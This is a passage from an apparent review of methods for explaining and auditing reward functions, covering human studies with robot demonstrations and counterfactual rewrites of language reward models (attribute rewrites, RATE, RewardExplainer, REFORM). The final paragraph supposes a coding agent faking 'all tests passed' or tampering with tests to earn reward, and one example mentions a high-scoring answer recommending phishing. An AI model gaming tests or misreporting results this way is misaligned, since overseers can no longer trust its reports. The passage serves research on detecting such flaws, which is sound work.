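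Some participants saw the two policies on the board where they had just given corrections. Others saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards, the second group recognised this 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the first. When the new policy was better on the board where participants had given corrections, the first group judged that board more accurately (89.8% compared with 77.7%). The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

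This supports the weight given to validity in CTEs, since validity also selects pairs with a large difference in reward. But Solomon and colleagues could measure that difference with the true reward, while an auditor has only R_θ. If R_θ gives the same reward for carrying a cup past a laptop as for carrying it over the laptop, a search for large differences will miss the pair that would expose the flaw.

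Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study flaws of this kind. A person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup may keep it upright every time but pass the laptop at varying distances, so the robot cannot tell whether distance matters. Their system looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. It then names the feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations. In tests with a physical robot, people gave more informative demonstrations after hearing which feature was uncertain than after watching the robot's behaviour or receiving no guidance.

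This result is the most relevant to repairing a reward function because the reward came to match what the person wants more closely. It suggests that people often miss a neglected feature when they only watch a robot. However, those who watched saw no alternative to the robot's behaviour, and a well-chosen one shown beside it might have drawn their attention to the laptop. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) attaches explanations to pairs of robot trajectories, which people compare to teach the robot a reward. But participants are told the four objectives in advance, so the study tests how well they can convey a goal, not whether they can discover what a learned reward function has missed.

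### Trajectories compared with states

None of these experiments compares trajectory pairs with edited states. The best evidence for edited states from human studies comes from Huber and colleagues' Pacman study, in which translated frames roughly doubled people's scores for naming the objects that mattered to each agent. Like the COViz studies, it tested whether people understood what the agents were rewarded for, but the tasks and scoring differ too much to compare the size of the benefit.

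Newer studies of state-based explanations don't show whether states work better than trajectories either. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial in which 70 people had to identify which features of an agent's surroundings had made it act unexpectedly. The control group received no explanation, so even a large benefit would not show how states compare with trajectories.

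*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations outside sequential tasks, using a model that predicts house prices. Counterfactuals that gave a single changed value did not significantly improve people's understanding or trust compared with no explanation, but those that gave a range of values improved both. Rewards are also numbers, so this result is a reason to doubt that one edited state or one alternative trajectory will teach a reader much. A series of edits that moves the cup steadily closer to the laptop might do better.

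Wehner's proposed study would only partly fill the gap, because no group would see a state beside an edited version of it. The study would also need to prevent people from answering from general knowledge, since they can guess that a reward function for a burning building favours rescues. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) does this in a simple way with a taxi task where yellow squares stand for mud and green hexagons for recharging stations, so participants can learn what the robot avoids only from the examples they see.

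## Reward models for language: rewriting a response or generating another

A reward model for language gives a single score to a whole response. To find out what raises the score, a developer can edit a finished response or generate a different one with the policy, which is the language model trained using the reward model.

The policy's actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action adds a token to the end. The environment is deterministic and allows any token at any step.

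Some of the difficulties with trajectory pairs in a gridworld don't arise with text. Any two responses to the same prompt start in the same state, so they form a pair without any search. Both are complete runs, so there is no need to choose a window or estimate how much reward the agent could still get afterwards. But rewards still have no natural scale. The training data are people's choices between responses to the same prompt, so adding a number that depends only on the prompt would not change the model's predictions of those choices.

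### Feasible but unlikely

Every string of tokens is feasible, so a feasibility constraint doesn't exclude any responses. An auditor can instead measure how likely the policy is to generate a given response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an edit replaces a token of probability 0.5 with one of probability 0.0005, and the other probabilities stay the same, the response becomes 1,000 times less likely.

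A high reward for an unlikely response can still affect the trained policy. Under the formula that Luo and colleagues used for the robot and the drawers, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales. Suppose that an odd phrase makes a response a million times less likely but raises its reward by 1.5. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odd version's probability relative to the original by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, so the odd version becomes more common than the original. With β = 0.5, the factor is only about 20 and the phrase remains very rare. The formula describes ideal training. In practice, the policy may never try the phrase and so never receive the reward for it.

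### Rewriting along chosen attributes

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) explain a reward model's preference between two responses. They rewrite the preferred response to make it worse and the rejected one to make it better, then compare each rewrite with the other original response. A rewrite is a counterfactual if it reverses the order of the rewards, and otherwise a "semifactual", which shows that the preference stays the same despite the change. Because they explain a comparison, they have a clear threshold for a valid counterfactual and don't need to choose a target reward.

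The language model GPT-4o rewrites responses along 15 attributes, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, it marks the relevant words in the response, then changes the response around those words. This gives 30 rewrites for each comparison.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 150 comparisons from each of three datasets, using three small open reward models. The table shows how often each method found at least one counterfactual for both responses in a comparison. Polyjuice is an older tool for altering text.

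| Dataset | Attribute rewrites | Random GPT-4o rewrites | Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (short conversations) | 69% | 22% | 26% |
| Helpful (short conversations) | 80% | 21% | 13% |
| HelpSteer2 (long responses) | 33% | 4% | no result |

The baselines had no instruction about whether to improve or worsen a response, and a random change seldom makes a poor response better than a good one. Jiang and colleagues give this as the main reason their method outperformed the baselines.

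Their rewrites stayed closer in meaning to the originals than the baselines' did, but many of the edits were large. The average word-level edit distance was 0.65 on the harmless data and 0.61 on the helpful data. If these distances are shares of the response's length, as the values suggest, a typical edit affected more than half of the words. Telling GPT-4o to stay near the marked words helped limit the edits. Without this instruction, the rewrites became so drastic that nearly all of them flipped the preference, and the share of comparisons in the helpful data with a semifactual for both responses fell from 74% to 13%.

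To describe a model as a whole, Jiang and colleagues count how often each attribute's rewrite flips the model's preference. Only one of the three models had trained on the harmless data. When the rewrites made preferred responses from these data worse, that model was most sensitive to harmlessness, private information, neutrality and whether the response avoided answering. Its ranking of the 15 attributes correlated at only 0.16 and 0.10 with the other models' rankings, which correlated at 0.68 with each other. The method therefore detected a known difference in training.

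Jiang and colleagues also found a flaw they had not been looking for. Many of the preferred responses to harmful questions ask something like "What do you mean?" When GPT-4o made such responses less appropriate, it often inserted "the hell". Jiang and colleagues collected 110 of these cases, and the three small models gave the rude version a higher reward in 51% to 75% of them. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%. These results are easier to interpret than most of the flip rates because the edit adds little more than two words.

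The flip rates are harder to interpret partly because of how Jiang and colleagues worded their instructions. For example, they ask GPT-4o to make the response less clear, but also worse overall than the other one. GPT-4o could satisfy both requests by adding a factual error, so a high flip rate for clarity is weak evidence that the reward model values clarity.

### When politeness brings length with it

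In this invented example, a customer asks whether a shop will take back a jacket after three weeks. The reward model gives each response 0.4 points plus 0.1 for every word, regardless of politeness.

| Version | Response | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No. Returns close after 14 days. | 6 | 1.0 |
| Polite rewrite | Thank you for asking. Unfortunately, we can only accept returns within 14 days, so I'm afraid we can't take the jacket back. | 22 | 2.6 |
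| Polite, same length | Sorry, returns close after 14 days. | 6 | 1.0 |

A developer who asks for a more polite version and gets the second response sees the reward rise by 1.6. All of the increase comes from the 16 extra words, but the developer would naturally conclude that the reward model favours politeness. A policy trained on this reward would learn to write longer responses, which could be as rude as before. The third response changes the tone but not the length, and the reward stays the same.

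In a gridworld, side effects such as the cleaning robot's later arrival follow from the environment's rules, whereas the extra words in the polite rewrite come from the rewriter's habits, since no rule ties politeness to length. The developer can detect the added length by counting words, but a slight change in confidence or formality is harder to notice.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, try to remove such side effects by rewriting each response a second time. They estimate how much an attribute changes the reward on average over a dataset, rather than explaining single comparisons. This average is closer to what an auditor of the whole function needs.

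The simplest way to estimate how an attribute such as sentiment affects reward is to compare average rewards, for example between positive and negative film reviews. This is unreliable if the negative reviews also contain more typos. Having GPT-4o rewrite each review with the opposite sentiment doesn't solve the problem, because it nearly always corrects typos too, even when told to change nothing else. The difference in reward between an original and its rewrite would therefore include the effect of the corrections.

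Reber and colleagues rewrite the rewrite back to the original sentiment and compare the two rewrites with each other. For a response y that lacks the attribute, the estimate is

R(y rewritten to have it) − R(that rewrite, rewritten to lack it)

For a response that has the attribute, the two rewrites happen in the opposite order. GPT-4o has now rewritten both versions, so neither contains typing mistakes.

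Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing mistakes only to the reviews that did. One such review received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o made it start with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Changing the opening back to a vowel left the reward at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. As they added more mistakes, the average estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the average from double rewrites stayed close to it.

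They prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. First, the side effects must follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute. Second, their effect on the reward must add to the attribute's effect, so a typing mistake must lower the reward by the same amount in a positive review as in a negative one.

The first assumption can fail in the jacket example. Suppose a rewriter turns the polite response into "No. The store only takes back items within 14 days of purchase, and yours is past that, so just keep the jacket." This also has 22 words and earns 2.6, so the double rewrite correctly gives politeness an effect of zero. But another rewriter might go back to "No. Returns close after 14 days." The estimate is then 2.6 − 1.0 = 1.6, the same error as before. Rewriting twice removes the effect of changes that occur in both directions,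 but not the effect of words that the rewriter adds for politeness and cuts for bluntness.

Reber and colleagues suggest checking the estimate by varying how strongly the two attributes are correlated in the data and seeing whether the estimate changes. This would not catch the error here, because if the second rewriter always writes 22 words when polite and 6 when blunt, the estimate is 1.6 whatever the originals look like.

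For real reward models, the double rewrite often gave very different results from the simple comparison of averages. It found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. One model, built partly to reduce this bias in an earlier model, had improved less than it seemed to.

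The appendix lists eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer site, with the rewards for all three versions. With a single rewrite, the reward model appears to favour the longer version in all eight, by 0.019 on average. With double rewrites, the average difference falls to 0.002, and the shorter version gets a higher reward in three cases. One original, about video games, begins without capital letters, and most of its apparent gain from length disappears once both versions are tidy. Eight answers are far too few for a general conclusion, but they show how large the correction can be.

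The second rewrite can also move the sentiment away from that of the original. In another sample, the original calls bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup, although the dataset labels its sentiment as negative. The positive rewrite calls it wonderful, and the rewrite of that calls it disappointing. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is 0.002 with a single rewrite and 0.052 with a double one, mostly because the final version is far more negative than the original. Reber and colleagues found a similar problem with neutral text, such as a question about folding clothes whose rewrite included the phrase "frustratingly square". They recommend using only data where the attribute is well defined.

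An average effect is also weak evidence about the incentives a reward model creates. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how a reward model's sensitivity affects the behaviour of a policy trained on it.

### Training a model to explain the rewards

Both methods need someone to name the attributes in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose its own explanations. The model reads a prompt and two responses, and states in a sentence why one of them might have received the higher reward, for example "Restates the original equation before solving it". The paper calls each such statement a mechanism.

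Training has three stages:

1. GPT-4o writes mechanisms for 4,825 pairs of responses, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes mechanisms for 4,000 more pairs. Another language model adds each proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores both rewrites.
3. A mechanism passes if adding the behaviour raised the reward and removing it lowered the reward. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write mechanisms that pass than ones that fail.

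Before each rewrite, a language model picks out short phrases that show the behaviour, and the rewriter makes its changes around them. These phrases resemble the marked words that Jiang and colleagues use.

The table shows how many mechanisms passed in both directions, on 300 new pairs with three mechanisms each. The explainer has 4 billion parameters and is the smallest of the three that He and colleagues trained.

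| Reward model | Jiang's attributes | GPT-4o | Explainer after stage 1 | Explainer after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| Skywork | 23% | 35% | 27% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 38% | 43% |

The explainer clearly learned something from the reward model's reactions that it had not learned from imitating GPT-4o, but more than half of its mechanisms still failed after training. The test is also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If every edit moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter of mechanisms would pass, and He and colleagues do not report how random edits perform on this test. Their comparison with attributes is also not quite fair to Jiang and colleagues, because GPT-4o picked three of the 15 attributes for each pair, whereas the original method tries all 15 and reports which ones flip the preference.

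Testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour catches some false results caused by the rewriter's side effects. If the rewriter always corrects typing mistakes and the corrections raise the reward, adding an irrelevant behaviour will seem to raise the reward, but so will removing it, and the behaviour fails the test. Politeness in the jacket example would still pass, even if length were the real cause, because adding politeness lengthens the response and raises the reward, and removing it does the opposite.

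An example from He and colleagues has a similar problem, because the rewrites change more than the mechanism they target. The prompt is "Why can cattle fly?", and the mechanism is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response is confused and mentions that cattle have wings. The rewriter puts "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the reward rises from 0.3 to 3.0. This makes the answer more direct, but it also corrects the false premise. For the better response, the rewriter moves the answer to the end and also deletes an offer of further help, and the reward falls from 7.1 to 5.8. Language models that graded such rewrites gave them more than 9 out of 10 on average, so a high grade does not guarantee that a rewrite changes only the target mechanism.

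He and colleagues also used the explainer to improve the reward models. They looked for mechanisms that passed both tests where the reward model disagreed with human judgement. For RM-Mistral, 50 pairs of responses yielded six suspected biases, including biases towards padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They added these features to responses that people had rejected, checked that the preferred responses were still better, and trained the reward models to score the altered responses lower. The table shows percentage scores on two tests of resistance to superficial features. "General data" means training on the same number of ordinary comparisons.

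| | Before | General data | With inserted biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

This is the cycle Wehner described, in which an explanation exposes a flaw and new data correct it. Ordinary data produced more than half of each gain on RewardHackBench, but the inserted biases accounted for most of the gain on JudgeBiasBench for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. He and colleagues did not compare the inserted biases with a list chosen by hand. Padding and polished style are commonly suspected biases, so a developer might have achieved much the same result without the explainer.

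### Letting the reward model steer the writing

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, generate new responses instead of editing old ones. Their method, REFORM, looks for good responses with a low reward and bad responses with a high one. To find a good response that the reward model misjudges, it starts with a policy that has learned to follow people's preferences, and repeats three steps for every token:

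1. Take the policy's five most probable next tokens.
2. Add each one to the text so far and let the reward model score the result.
3. Choose a token by weighing a low reward against a high probability under the policy.

REFORM uses the reward model to steer a policy towards responses with low scores, and the policy is supposed to keep those responses acceptable. To find bad responses with a high reward, REFORM instead steers a policy trained on reversed preferences towards high scores.

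REFORM treats the response as a trajectory, since each token changes which tokens are likely to come next. Limiting the choice to five tokens at each step keeps the search close to what the policy would write. When Pathmanathan and Huang allowed ten or more, REFORM found more bad responses with a high reward, but the text became less readable. Even with five candidates per token, a 50-token response has about 9 × 10³⁴ possible versions, and REFORM scores only 250 partial responses along a single path.

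Scoring unfinished text raises the window problem again. The reward model learned from complete responses, and a token that lowers the score now may lead to an ending that raises it. Pathmanathan and Huang would ideally average over all possible endings, but this would take too much computation, so they rely on earlier evidence that scores of unfinished text work well enough in practice.

REFORM was compared with random edits and with the attribute rewrites of Jiang and colleagues, using reward models trained on two harmlessness datasets. REFORM was better at finding good responses that received a lower reward than the original rejected response, which the other two methods largely failed to do. However, it found bad responses with a high reward in fewer cases than they did.

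Some of the failures are convincing. When a user asked how to steal personal data, the reward model gave 6.0 to a misspelled answer that recommended phishing, compared with 3.4 and 2.8 for the two original responses. Other failures are debatable. One user asked what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The preferred response suggested glitter and scored 3.2, the rejected one suggested dirt or cat litter and scored 0.7, and REFORM produced a garbled refusal that scored −3.6. Pathmanathan and Huang count the refusal as a good response that the reward model wrongly rejects, but many people would call it a poor answer to a fairly innocent question.

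The refusal also differs from the glitter response in content, length and spelling, so a reader cannot tell which difference lowered the reward. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM finds failures but does not explain them. Attribute rewrites at least suggest a reason, and they make reward models easy to compare because several models can score the same set of rewrites. But they can only reveal flaws that involve the chosen attributes. A developer could use both methods by taking a response that REFORM found and correcting its spelling, capitals and length one at a time to see when the reward recovers.

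Pathmanathan and Huang added the failures to the training data, generating variants for only 5% of the original pairs, and retrained the reward model from scratch. The retrained model handled padded, repetitive and misspelled responses better on average, but those with odd capitals slightly worse. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Training the existing model further on the failures alone reduced its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

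### When a changed step changes the rest

A finished response is harder to edit when its parts depend on each other, as they do in a chain of reasoning. In an example from He et al., RM-Mistral scores two wrong solutions to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, where the correct answer is v = −1. The first just gives v = 4 and receives a reward of 2.4. The second works through the problem, wrongly reaches 2v = 48, concludes that v = 24 and receives 4.8. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the second lowers its reward by 3.6.

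Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the faulty step affects the reward, and corrects it to 2v = −2. If the rest stays the same, the response goes from 2v = −2 to v = 24. The change in reward then combines the gain from correcting the step with the loss from introducing a contradiction. Alternatively, the auditor can delete everything after the corrected step and let the policy continue, which will probably lead to v = −1. That response would be consistent, but its final answer would also change. The first method is an input edit, and the second produces a trajectory pair that branches at the corrected step. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the auditor would need to generate several continuations and average their rewards.

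A reward model that scores each step separately makes it easier to see where the reward changes. But the auditor then has to add up or average several rewards, and the problems with short windows and potential-based shaping apply again.

When an agent uses tools, an auditor can edit its record into one that could not have occurred. Suppose a coding agent edits a program, runs the tests and reports to the user. The policy writes the program and the report, but the computer produces the test results, so changing "3 tests failed" to "all tests passed" without fixing the program creates an impossible record. The edit is still a good way to measure how much the reward model relies on that line. To learn whether the reward gives the agent an incentive to fix the program or to tamper with the tests, the auditor has to restore the computer to its earlier state, try each course of action and score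 what actually happens.
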